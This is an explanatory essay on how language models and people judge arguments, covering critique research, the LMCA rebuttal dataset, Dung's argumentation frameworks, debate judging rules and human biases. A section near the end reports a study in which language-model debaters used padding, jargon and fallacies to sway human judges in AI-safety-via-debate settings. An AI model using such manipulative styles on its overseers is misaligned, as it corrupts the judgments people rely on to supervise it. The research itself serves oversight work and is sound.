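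*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that models distinguished strong from weak arguments about as well as people did, and that combining several models' predictions did better than people. The data came from online debates in which users had voted, so the models were predicting which arguments readers found convincing. A model can do this well by using patterns in what appeals to readers, without detecting that a popular argument is unsound.

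### Spotting a flaw and stating it

Judging involves at least two abilities, noticing that something is wrong and explaining what it is. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared both with the ability to write. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, to classify summaries as flawed or not, and to write critiques of summaries. They measured each ability by the quality of the summaries that resulted from using it, which put all three on the same scale.

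| Ability | Measure |
|---|---|
| Generating (G) | Average quality of a single summary |
| Discriminating (D) | Average quality if the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed |
| Critiquing (C) | Average quality if the model writes two summaries and critiques both, and people's ratings of the critiques determine which one to keep |

If D is higher than G, the model can detect, to some extent, when its own work is poor. If D is higher than C, it detects flaws that its critiques don't convey to a person. Saunders and colleagues found that D and C were both higher than G, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, D was also higher than C, and the difference was about the same for small and large models. Among simpler tasks with known answers, D was higher than C on a logic puzzle but lower on addition and reading comprehension.

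So in the task closest to ordinary writing, these models were better at choosing than at criticising, the reverse of what happened with Aunt Dahlia. But a model can get a high D without understanding the flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of the worker who wrote a summary and have learned that this worker's summaries are often bad. A judge of arguments could take the same shortcut, for example by preferring rebuttals that sound as if a philosopher had written them.

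The models in this study also had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, so the existence of a critique did not show that the summary had a flaw. The researchers therefore trained the models to predict separately whether a critique was valid and helpful.

### Is the knowledge already there?

Someone might object that a model which argues well must already have the knowledge it needs to judge. Writing the good rebuttal to the Aunt Dahlia argument requires recognizing that Premise 2 makes a moral claim. If the model then gives the bad rebuttal 0.9, it has failed to apply that knowledge, and better instructions or a little training should fix this. On this view, the gap between arguing and judging is a problem of *elicitation*, of getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

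Several findings support this. Claude Opus 4 wrote down the fact that refutes the bad rebuttal before praising it. Li and colleagues improved a model's judging by training it on its own answers, without telling it which ones were correct. Cooper and colleagues give a reason to expect hidden ability. Models learn from both good and bad philosophical writing, so by default they might not judge as well as they could. Training a model to please its users, or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas, might hide the ability further. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) relies on a similar idea. It proposes measuring how well a model can tell good responses from bad ones before further training, and using that to predict how well it will write afterward.

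But a model can write a good rebuttal without being able to tell that it is good. If it attacks Premise 1 in some samples and Premise 2 in others, it will sooner or later write the right rebuttal, even if it never rates that rebuttal above the wrong one. The same model can also write rebuttals to true positions, which shows that it can produce the form of a rebuttal but doesn't show that it can tell when one succeeds.

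In some cases, a model seems to lack the knowledge it needs both to write a good answer and to recognize one, and better instructions can't supply that knowledge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared two answers by a smaller model, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The answer with feedback should have won every time. The large model chose it 88% of the time when it could have improved the original answer by itself, but only 72% of the time when it could not.

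Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Cooper and colleagues tested ten pairs of models, mostly from 2025, with and without extended "thinking". It sometimes improved their judging of rebuttals and sometimes worsened it, mostly by small amounts. The researchers' best guess is that models learn this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

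Even if the model has the knowledge to judge an argument, researchers need a way to recognise when they have elicited it. They can check its verdicts on trivia against an answer key, but for conceptual questions they need human ratings or an indirect sign, such as whether the model agrees with itself. Training on self-agreement is risky. A model that writes the objection to Premise 1 and then judges that objection sound is consistent, and training on such pairs would make it more confident in the mistake.

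## What makes one argument stronger than another

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, two theorists of rhetoric, asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that should. Researchers still use "strong" in both senses. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and combined them into one scheme. They found the meaning of "strength" too unclear to include, so they used three other standards instead.

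### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

| Standard | Main question | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Logical quality | Do the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion? | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
| Rhetorical quality | Does the argument persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a suitable style and a good order |
| Dialectical quality | Does the argument help to resolve the disagreement? | Whether the audience accepts it as a fair contribution, whether it brings a conclusion closer, and whether it answers the objections one could expect |

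A premise is acceptable if it is rational to believe it, and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. The library argument from earlier has a plausible and relevant premise, that fines put some poor readers off borrowing. But the premises aren't sufficient, because the library might be able to help those readers without abolishing fines for everyone.

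Compare the earlier rebuttal to that argument with a new one:

1. "The library could exempt readers on low incomes and keep fines for everyone else."
2. "My neighbour waited five months for the last novel her late husband had been reading. The man who finally brought it back just shrugged. Abolish fines, and that will happen to all of us."

The first rebuttal is logically better. The second relies on a single case from a time when the library did charge fines, so if anything it suggests that fines don't work. Many people would still find the second more moving, so it is rhetorically better. The first is also dialectically better, because it accepts the aim of helping poor readers and proposes something both sides could agree to. It would be even better if it addressed the obvious reply that some people would be too embarrassed to apply for an exemption.

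An argument's logical and dialectical quality can also differ. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and executing a person violates that right. The conclusion follows and the wording is clear. But many supporters of the death penalty reject the first premise, so the argument may do little to settle their dispute with opponents.

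The dialectical standard cannot reasonably require an argument to answer every possible objection, since there may be infinitely many. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore ask only that it answer the objections its author could anticipate. Even this is rare in practice. Three experts rated 304 arguments from a debate website, and only one argument got the top score on this standard from most of them.

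People can apply the three standards separately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a dataset in which crowdworkers made nearly 14,000 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two arguments by a single standard.

### Why persuasiveness is not soundness

An argument is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. Few everyday arguments meet this standard, and often nobody knows whether a premise is true. So logicians usually ask instead for premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and call an argument that has them *cogent*.

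The same argument can persuade one group of people and not another, but whether it is sound doesn't depend on who hears it. A long, correct proof may not persuade people who can't follow it, while a story about a widow may persuade a whole town council even if the argument is unsound.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej defines a cogent argument as one "by which you ought to be persuaded", and he makes cogency relative to a person and a context. The same premises can give one person good reason to accept a conclusion, but not someone who knows of evidence against those premises. Whether a person *ought* to be persuaded is a different question from whether they will be.

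Experts' ratings of the 304 arguments were closely correlated across the standards. Logical and rhetorical quality had a correlation of 0.81, and each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with dialectical quality. Some correlation is expected, because good reasons are one means of persuasion. But this is weak evidence that a judge could assess logic by persuasiveness, because the experts gave their opinion of how persuasive each text was, and nobody measured whether it changed any minds. Most of the texts were also poor. By majority, the experts gave 184 of them the lowest score for persuasiveness and only nine the highest, so much of the correlation may come from texts that failed on every standard. The correlation could be much lower among rebuttals by skilled debaters or by a model trained to persuade.

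Laypeople seem to mix the standards. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, studied 736 pairs of arguments from which crowdworkers had picked the more convincing one without any guidelines. The crowdworkers' choices correlated equally with the experts' scores for logical quality and for rhetorical quality (a rank correlation of 0.59 for both). In one pair, both arguments claimed that advancing the common good is better than pursuing personal goals. One listed people who had done so, including George Washington, Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King, and pointed out that we honour them. The other said that it is better to give than to receive. The crowdworkers preferred the list and described it as more credible and better thought through. The list contains more facts, but Edison is a weak example because he also did very well for himself, and showing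 that we honour people who serve the common good doesn't show that their choice was better.

Some disagreement between judges may be unavoidable. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls judging argument quality a prime example of a subjective task, in which people with different experiences, personalities and values will reach conflicting verdicts, to some extent even about logic. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) argue in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* that people can still identify features that make an argument objectively bad, even if nobody can lay down criteria for good ones. They propose eight criteria for identifying bad arguments.

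### The LMCA dataset and its seven scores

LMCA aims to replace general labels such as "convincing" with expert scores for specific properties of a rebuttal. When Cooper and colleagues described the dataset in September 2025, it had 951 rated rebuttals to 442 positions. They report that by August 2026 it had 1,461 rebuttals to 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings in total.

In the 2025 version, 168 of the positions came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote most of the text of another 68. The rest came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, other datasets or the researchers themselves. The topics include AI safety, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). Positions range from one line to a long essay.

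Raters give each rebuttal seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the rebuttal refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the rebuttal is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? (Lower is better.) |
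| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The standard is mostly logical. A rater who finds a rebuttal insightful and well written might raise its overall score from 0.5 to 0.6, but style alone can't raise a score by more than that. Appeals to authority add no strength. A reply to a defense of dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different, scores zero if its only objection is that most philosophers reject the view.

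Bad arguments, like wrong examples, make a rebuttal less correct, but one excellent argument among nine bad ones should usually weaken the position as much as it would by itself. A rebuttal can also be entirely true and not weaken the position at all, if it only corrects details that don't matter.

Cooper and colleagues also tell raters to give a very low score to a rebuttal that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. Raters shouldn't mark a rebuttal down just because they had already thought of it. They should imagine someone who found the position compelling and had not yet considered any objections, and ask how far the rebuttal should change that person's mind.

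### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

Suppose that a position has this form: X has a 50% chance of being true, Y independently has a 50% chance of being true, and either one is enough for Z. Z is then false only if both X and Y are false, so

P(Z) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

If a rebuttal shows that X is false, Z depends on Y alone, and its probability falls to 50%. The position has lost 25 of its 75 percentage points, so the centrality of attacking X is

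(0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 1/3

Now suppose that the attack is only half successful and X becomes half as likely as before. Its strength is 1/2. X now has a probability of 25%, so

P(Z) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%

(0.75 − 0.625) / 0.75 = 1/6

Multiplying the rebuttal's centrality by its strength, here 1/3 × 1/2, measures how much of the position it has destroyed. An average would not, because a rebuttal that completely refutes an irrelevant remark has a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0, and would score 0.5 although it leaves the position intact.

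Failed attacks don't change the product of a rebuttal's centrality and strength. If a rebuttal refutes X and also attacks Y without success, its centrality rises to 1, because the position would collapse if both claims were false. Its strength falls to 1/3, so the product is still 1/3.

The arithmetic is less exact when several attacks each partly succeed. If a rebuttal makes both X and Y half as likely, the probability of Z falls to about 44%, a relative loss of about 42%, whereas multiplying a centrality of 1 by a strength of 1/2 gives 50%. The product is supposed to show how far the rebuttal refutes the position as a whole, so a rater who followed the definitions would have to lower the strength a little.

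The second reason to multiply is that raters often can't tell how to divide a weakness between the two scores. One of the positions in LMCA recommends approval voting, a system in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. A rebuttal might correctly say that approval voting fails some criterion, but wrongly claim that the criterion is extremely important. Raters could treat this as a failed attack on a central claim, that approval voting meets all the important criteria, or as a successful attack on an unimportant claim, that it meets this particular one. Both descriptions are fair, and both give a low product.

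A real rebuttal to the same position shows this at work. The position claims, among other things, that approval voting lets people express their preferences honestly without having to vote strategically. The rebuttal describes a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B seems the most honest thing to do. But if Alice is sure that C will lose, and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. So she does have to think strategically. Four raters scored this rebuttal, and the products below follow from their scores:

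| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden differed a lot on centrality and strength but hardly at all on their product, and they gave the same overall score. All four thought the rebuttal was clear and almost entirely correct. It still got only about 0.3 overall, because it doesn't address other arguments for the position. For example, approval voting is easy to understand, and it stops two similar candidates from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win. A judge who considered only whether the rebuttal was correct would rate it much too highly.

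### Judging arguments without settling the conclusion

The dataset depends on the idea that people can judge arguments about conceptual questions without first answering the questions. Cooper and colleagues break this idea into several claims. Judging an argument is less contentious than judging a conclusion. It is easier when the argument is presented with the existing arguments, claims and theories around it. Judging one property, such as centrality, is sometimes easier than judging overall quality. Judging arguments also helps people make progress on the conclusions.

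They admit that these claims are hard to justify theoretically, and offer some evidence instead. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence only partly supports the first claim. Two philosophers can agree that students should learn the objection about killing one person to save five, yet disagree completely about how much it damages utilitarianism.

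The raters' disagreements are better evidence. After long discussions of 52 rebuttals, the raters still differed widely on only three. One of these disagreements was about what the text meant, and the other two show where the idea has problems.

The first of these concerns the position that a lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. The rebuttal compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs right after birth. Both have lived with the same limits for practically their whole lives, so it seems odd to say that the first is free to walk and the second is not. Cooper rated the rebuttal 0.35 overall, and three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. It works only on people who find that distinction odd. Someone who already thinks of freedom as the absence of interference probably won't, so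 their view of the conclusion affects their rating of the argument.

In the other case, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The rebuttal is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners shouldn't override it even for the sake of equality. The overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy would obviously have thought of this objection already and decided that equality mattered more.

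More context could help raters judge the rebuttal to the relocation proposal, but it probably wouldn't help them decide whether the example about legs is compelling. If the proposal had included a paragraph about the right to choose one's home, the raters would have known whether the rebuttal added anything. Another position in the dataset, which compares selecting a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby, also needed more context. One rebuttal to it relies on the view that an act can only be wrong if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find this view attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against it, and the raters weren't always sure how far to take those into account.

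Cooper and colleagues see such problems as support for their claim about context. They infer this from the kinds of cases that caused trouble; they did not have people rate the same rebuttal with and without background. They also report that differences over intuitions and conclusions caused far less disagreement than differences over interpretation. That is encouraging, but four of the six raters were co-authors, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

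### When a rebuttal meets a rebuttal

Scoring each rebuttal separately doesn't determine whether a position holds, especially if some of the rebuttals have been answered. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a way to calculate which arguments survive such an exchange. Dung starts from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the other government for not recognising his own. The second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. He then says that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it, and he wins if the exchange stops there.

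Dung's *argumentation framework* has only two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, give a simple example with three arguments:

- A: Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill.
- B: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone use.
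- C: Mary is a singer, so she doesn't have a speech disorder.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The most cautious version of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks. Here, that is C.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. C attacks B, so B is out.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all out. B was the only attacker of A, so A is back in.
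4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

The return of A is called *reinstatement*.

The calculation can also get stuck. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other, so the cautious method has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts neither. Dung also defines a bolder method, which finds the largest possible sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that counter every attack from outside. Nixon's case has two such sets, each containing one argument.

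The two methods can disagree about an argument that isn't itself part of the stand-off. Suppose someone argues that Cody can't escape by flying, because Cody doesn't fly. Someone else objects that Cody is a bird. One person replies that Cody is a rabbit, and another that Cody is a cat. These replies contradict each other, so the cautious method accepts none of the arguments. The bolder method accepts the original argument, because Cody isn't a bird under either reply.

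Rahwan and colleagues tested how people reason about both kinds of case. When C defeated B, participants regained some but not all of their confidence in A. They regained about as much when two contradictory replies defeated B, which fits the bolder method better.

The incomplete recovery may be sensible. Some singers stutter when they speak, so argument C doesn't completely defeat argument B, and someone who knows this should keep a little doubt about Mary's phone bill. The calculation can't represent such doubt. Dung deliberately ignores what the arguments contain and takes the list of attacks as given. Somebody has to decide beforehand that C defeats B, which is the same kind of judgment the experts made about the Aunt Dahlia rebuttals.

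This gap becomes serious with language models. Suppose the only objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument is the good one, that Premise 2 makes a moral claim, so the argument is out. If a model writes a reply to that objection, and someone enters the reply as an attack without checking whether it makes sense, the objection is out and the argument stands again. A reply to that reply would put the argument out again. Since a model can write a reply to almost anything, the result would depend only on whether the replies stopped at an odd or even number. A judge can prevent this by leaving out the attacks that fail.

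A rebuttal that only partly succeeds is harder to represent in Dung's framework, where one argument either attacks another or doesn't. The rebuttal to approval voting got an overall score of about 0.3. If a judge enters it as an attack on the whole position and nobody answers it, the position is rejected, including the advantages of approval voting that the rebuttal didn't address. If the judge leaves it out, Alice's problem has no effect on the result. Splitting the position into separate arguments would help, but the judge would then have to decide how much each one matters, which the centrality score was meant to measure.

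## What skilled human judges do and where they err

Dung's calculation requires someone to decide first which attacks succeed. Competitive debaters have developed written rules and judge training for such decisions. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), teams of students argue for or against a statement, called the motion, and a panel of judges ranks the teams. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) explains how the judges should do this. Its text goes back to the 2015 championships in Malaysia. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for the 2026 championships in Sofia, so today's judges may follow slightly different rules.

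### How debate judges reach a verdict

Judges begin by setting aside their own views and taking the role of an "ordinary intelligent voter". This imaginary person reads newspapers often and in depth but knows no specialist literature, has no settled opinion on the motion and comes from no particular country. The voter can follow a complicated argument once somebody explains it, but mentioning the Laffer curve, an economists' diagram relating tax rates to tax revenue, adds nothing to a speech unless the speaker explains it. Judges may not use the role to excuse low standards, for example by crediting an irrational speech because an ordinary voter would have fallen for it.

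The judges then reconstruct what each side claimed and what reasons it gave. WUDC forbids judges to invent arguments for a team, finish its incomplete ones or rebut its bad ones. When a judge says that a speaker was "getting at a good point", WUDC regards this as an excuse for making up an argument the judge would have liked to hear. Cooper and colleagues noticed the same temptation among people who rate vague rebuttals. In a debate about legalising drugs, for example, saying that some drugs are less harmful than others isn't yet an argument, because nobody has explained why that is a reason to legalise anything, and the other side can safely ignore it.

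Judges also keep track of what went unanswered. A reasonably plausible claim counts until an opponent answers it, even if the debate has moved on and the judge can see a flaw in it. It still loses to a well-reasoned argument that needs fewer unsupported assumptions. When a team has no chance to answer a point, for instance because the last speaker explains something in a new way, the judges have to estimate how well the point would have stood up to a reply. WUDC treats this as a last resort because the judges are using their own reasoning in place of the teams'.

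Next, the judges decide what each side had to prove. This depends partly on the motion. A team that wants to give law-abiding citizens priority for vaccines in major epidemics doesn't have to show that nobody else should get a vaccine. Arguments made during the debate can add to what a side must prove. Suppose the motion is that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy, and the opposition argues that assassination breaks international law. If the government side agrees but gives reasons why an illegal act can still be legitimate, the opposition now has to show that illegality makes an act illegitimate, and further proof of illegality doesn't help. A judge who misses this might reward a long and accurate argument for a point that nobody disputes.

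Teams may also argue about what makes a policy good, so a judge shouldn't assume that only consequences count. If one side makes a good case that war is always wrong, the practical benefits of an invasion lose much of their weight. WUDC advises judges not to dismiss those benefits completely, since no team is likely to prove its moral standard beyond doubt.

Finally, the judges weigh the surviving points against each other by how much each one matters to what the sides had to prove and how well the speakers supported it. The number and cleverness of the arguments don't count. Moral arguments have no automatic advantage over practical ones. *Adjudicating a CARD Debate*, a guide for judges of student debates, has similar steps: find the main disagreements, determine which arguments still stand after the responses, and use the weighing that the students provided.

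A WUDC panel has about 15 minutes to agree on a ranking, and votes if it can't. One judge then explains the result to the teams, comparing them in pairs and naming the decisive arguments. Even a unanimous panel should go through its reasons before settling on a ranking, because judges who share a hunch can easily choose a result and look for a justification afterwards.

Some of what skilled judges do is convention. At WSDC, the world championship for school teams, content and style each count for 40% of the marks and strategy for 20%. WUDC, the world championship for university teams, doesn't mark style separately, and a powerful sentence that gives no reasons earns no credit. Competent judges at the two championships could therefore rank the same two speeches in opposite orders.

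### A verdict on library fines

An invented debate illustrates the procedure. The motion is that the city library should abolish fines for late books. Mira speaks for it and Tom against it, and each speaks twice.

Mira begins by arguing that fines put some poor readers off borrowing, and that staff spend hours every week chasing small debts when they could be helping readers. Tom answers that the library could exempt readers on low incomes. He adds that without fines, people would keep popular books for months. Mira replies that many poor readers would never apply for an exemption, because proving their income at a desk is humiliating. In his last speech, Tom suggests automatically exempting everyone who already receives housing benefit. He also notes that Mira has ignored the waiting times, which he considers the most important issue because lending books is what a library is for.

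A judge's notes might look like this:

| Point | Speaker | Response | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines put poor readers off | Mira | Exempt them automatically | Little, if the exemption would work |
| Staff waste hours on small debts | Mira | None | All of it |
| People would keep popular books for months | Tom | None | All of it |

Mira has to show that abolishing fines is better than keeping them and, since Tom has proposed an exemption, better than keeping them only for borrowers who aren't exempt. Tom doesn't have to show that fines are fair or popular. Mira's point about the staff still holds with the exemption, because the library would have to collect fines from most borrowers. Tom's point about waiting times still holds too. Neither speaker gave any evidence, but Tom wins narrowly because he explained why waiting times matter most, while Mira never said how important staff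 time is.

The judge could give the reasons in one sentence: the automatic exemption answers Mira's main point, and of the two points that nobody answered, only Tom's came with a reason why it mattered.

Another competent judge might disagree. Tom suggested the automatic exemption in the final speech, so Mira couldn't reply, and the judge has to estimate how well it would have withstood her objections. Many poor readers may not receive housing benefit. A judge who thinks this a serious problem will restore some weight to Mira's first point and may decide that she won.

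### Knowledge of the subject and skill in judging

Suppose the judge has read that several libraries abolished their fines and got their books back as quickly as before. Tom's best point is then probably false. Under WUDC's rules, the judge must ignore this evidence, because a well-informed voter without specialist knowledge wouldn't know it. That is fair to Tom, who can't reply to something nobody said. But a city council deciding what to do about its fines would be foolish to ignore it. The council would learn from the judge's verdict only who argued better with the material in the debate.

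Much of what the judge did required no knowledge of libraries. Anyone who listens carefully can notice that the point about staff time went unanswered, or that the exemption changed what Mira had to show. WSDC expects judges to be able to summarise a debate fairly, at least to themselves, before evaluating it, which is good practice in any field. But deciding whether people would really keep books for months takes knowledge of libraries, which practice in judging does not provide.

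Judging skill can't be completely separated from subject knowledge. A judge needs some knowledge just to decide whether a claim is wildly implausible. The experts who rate rebuttals for LMCA need much more, because one of their scores depends on how much of a rebuttal is true. An excellent debate judge who had never studied decision theory could give full marks to a confident false statement about it.

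### Rating arguments one agrees with

People find it hard to set aside their own views when judging an argument. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion seems true. For example, the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; so cigarettes are good for the health" is valid, but its absurd conclusion makes it look invalid. *Myside bias* is a broader term for the tendency to evaluate evidence and arguments in favour of one's own opinions.

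The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West developed the Argument Evaluation Test to measure how well people judge an argument's quality separately from whether they agree with it. Participants read fictional exchanges and rate the strength of a rebuttal in each one. *How to test rationality?*, an online discussion on The Philosophy Forum, describes a version with 23 items, each about a belief that a character called Dale defends. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* explains that participants' ratings are compared with expert judgments. The original study used the median rating of eight experts.

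The analysis estimates how far each participant's ratings depend on quality and how far on opinion. In simplified form:

rating = a + b₁ × (experts' rating) + b₂ × (participant's agreement with the belief)

An ideal judge has a high b₁ and a b₂ of zero. Suppose the experts consider two rebuttals equally good. Each defends one of Dale's beliefs, and a participant rates their agreement with those beliefs as 4 and 1 on a four-point scale. If the participant's b₂ is 0.5, they will rate the rebuttal defending the belief they agree with 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 points higher. People who score high on *actively open-minded thinking*, the willingness to revise one's views in light of evidence, tend to do well on the test. But because the eight experts set the standard, a participant who noticed a flaw that most of them had missed would lose marks for it.

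In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies, mixed with 20 strong arguments, on cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One fallacy was that the world shouldn't use more nuclear power because forcefully splitting atomic nuclei is unnatural. They told participants to be objective and think only about how well each argument justified its claim. On a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5, participants still gave fallacies on their own side an average of 2.63, compared with 1.98 for fallacies on the other side.

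On average, attitudes explained 21% of the variation in how participants rated the fallacies, compared with 7.4% for thinking styles and scientific literacy combined. Participants recognised personal attacks most easily (1.71) and had the most trouble with slippery slopes (2.67), which predict dire consequences without good reason.

Some of the difference between 2.63 and 1.98 may be reasonable. Another fallacious argument was that cannabis should be legal because many people who abuse harder drugs would switch to it. The argument gives no evidence for this prediction, but someone who has seen such evidence elsewhere can supply it, and may also be more likely to favour legalisation. This defence doesn't apply to personal attacks or to circular arguments, which use the conclusion as its own support.

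Intelligence alone doesn't stop people from favoring their own side. Stanovich and West told one group of people that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. They told another group the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. More intelligent participants were just as biased. Each participant saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to notice the inconsistency. A debate judge is in a similar position, and could try imagining the other side making the same argument.

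Ability seems to help more when people know that they should ignore their opinions. In tasks that explicitly tell them to do so, such as judging whether the conclusion about cigarettes follows, more intelligent people show less belief bias. Marin and colleagues also gave such instructions, and found that participants with better scientific reasoning and more analytic thinking styles were less biased and, in particular, better at rejecting fallacies on their own side. Some earlier studies had found that sophisticated people use their skills to defend what they already believe, but Marin and colleagues found no sign of this.

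### Other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic about people as judges. They think reasoning evolved for arguing with others, which makes people biased and lazy when they produce arguments for their own opinions but fairly demanding when they evaluate someone else's. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others tested this by having people solve short logic problems and explain their answers, then later showing them one of their own explanations as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

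Similarly, under WUDC's rules, debaters shouldn't assume that they know the right result of their own debate. They miss things while preparing speeches, they know what they meant even if they didn't express it, and they listen to the other side mainly for weaknesses. According to WUDC, even the best judge could not reliably judge a debate they were speaking in.

The results from Finland are a problem for a simple version of Mercier and Sperber's claim. Participants were lenient towards fallacies that supported their own side, even though other people had written them. So people seem to be demanding mainly when they disagree. Mercier and Sperber could reply that scrutiny is most useful then, and that a group with mixed opinions would scrutinize every argument.

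Demanding judges are also not necessarily accurate, since someone who rejects everything the other side says will reject its good arguments along with its bad ones. The experiment with logic problems is some evidence that people are more discerning than that, because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. But those problems had correct answers that anyone could work out, and it is less clear that people would be as discerning about an argument on free will.

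### Manipulative rhetoric

The way a speaker presents a case can mislead even judges with no stake in the outcome. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 68 written debates between language models about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side, either the right or the wrong one, used one of four manipulative styles: dwelling on facts from the opening, padding, jargon or fallacious reasoning. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty.

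The manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. None was statistically significant alone, and the study can't show which style works best, if any does.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used a manipulative style and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half of the difference is the reported shift:

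(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6

The first side won 70.8% of the debates without manipulation. This suggests that manipulation helped the second side a great deal and didn't help the first side at all. But only 72 participants judged those debates, so the 70.8% is imprecise. The researchers also chose debates that could sway a judge, and the effect could be smaller in ordinary ones.

Participants were poor at noticing manipulation. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read a debate without any. Only 88 of 297 correctly identified the side using a manipulative style. Those 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But discounting a manipulative speaker sometimes means discounting the one who is right, and they were no better at finding the culprit (52% correct against 51%).

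Participants identified the real culprit about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the most confident were right less than half the time. Accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and the stories differed a lot in difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, and the truthful side spoke first in the two easier stories. Order may have mattered, but with four stories its effect is hard to separate from that of difficulty. This problem doesn't affect the 8.6 points, because each side used the manipulative styles in some of the debates about every story.

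The explanations hint at what better judges might be doing. Participants who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 86 of 186 (46%) for the others. Most of this difference came from a story about a stolen necklace. Heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief, but many readers were more impressed by a colonel's baggy suit, because he could have hidden the jewels in its large pockets. In the easiest story, participants who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Those who relied on it were also still vulnerable to manipulation, and chose the manipulative side in 31 of 45 cases.

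Participants who based their decision on contradictions in a story or testimony chose the manipulative side in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the others. Eight people are far too few to show that checking for consistency protects a judge. If three more of them had chosen the manipulative side, the proportion would have been 5 of 8, about the same as in the other group. All eight had also read the easiest story, which could explain the difference just as well.

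### Does training help?

WUDC assumes that people can learn to judge. Its *Training Resources* include a five-module programme for new judges, and some newcomers start as trainees, who join the panel's discussion but have no vote.

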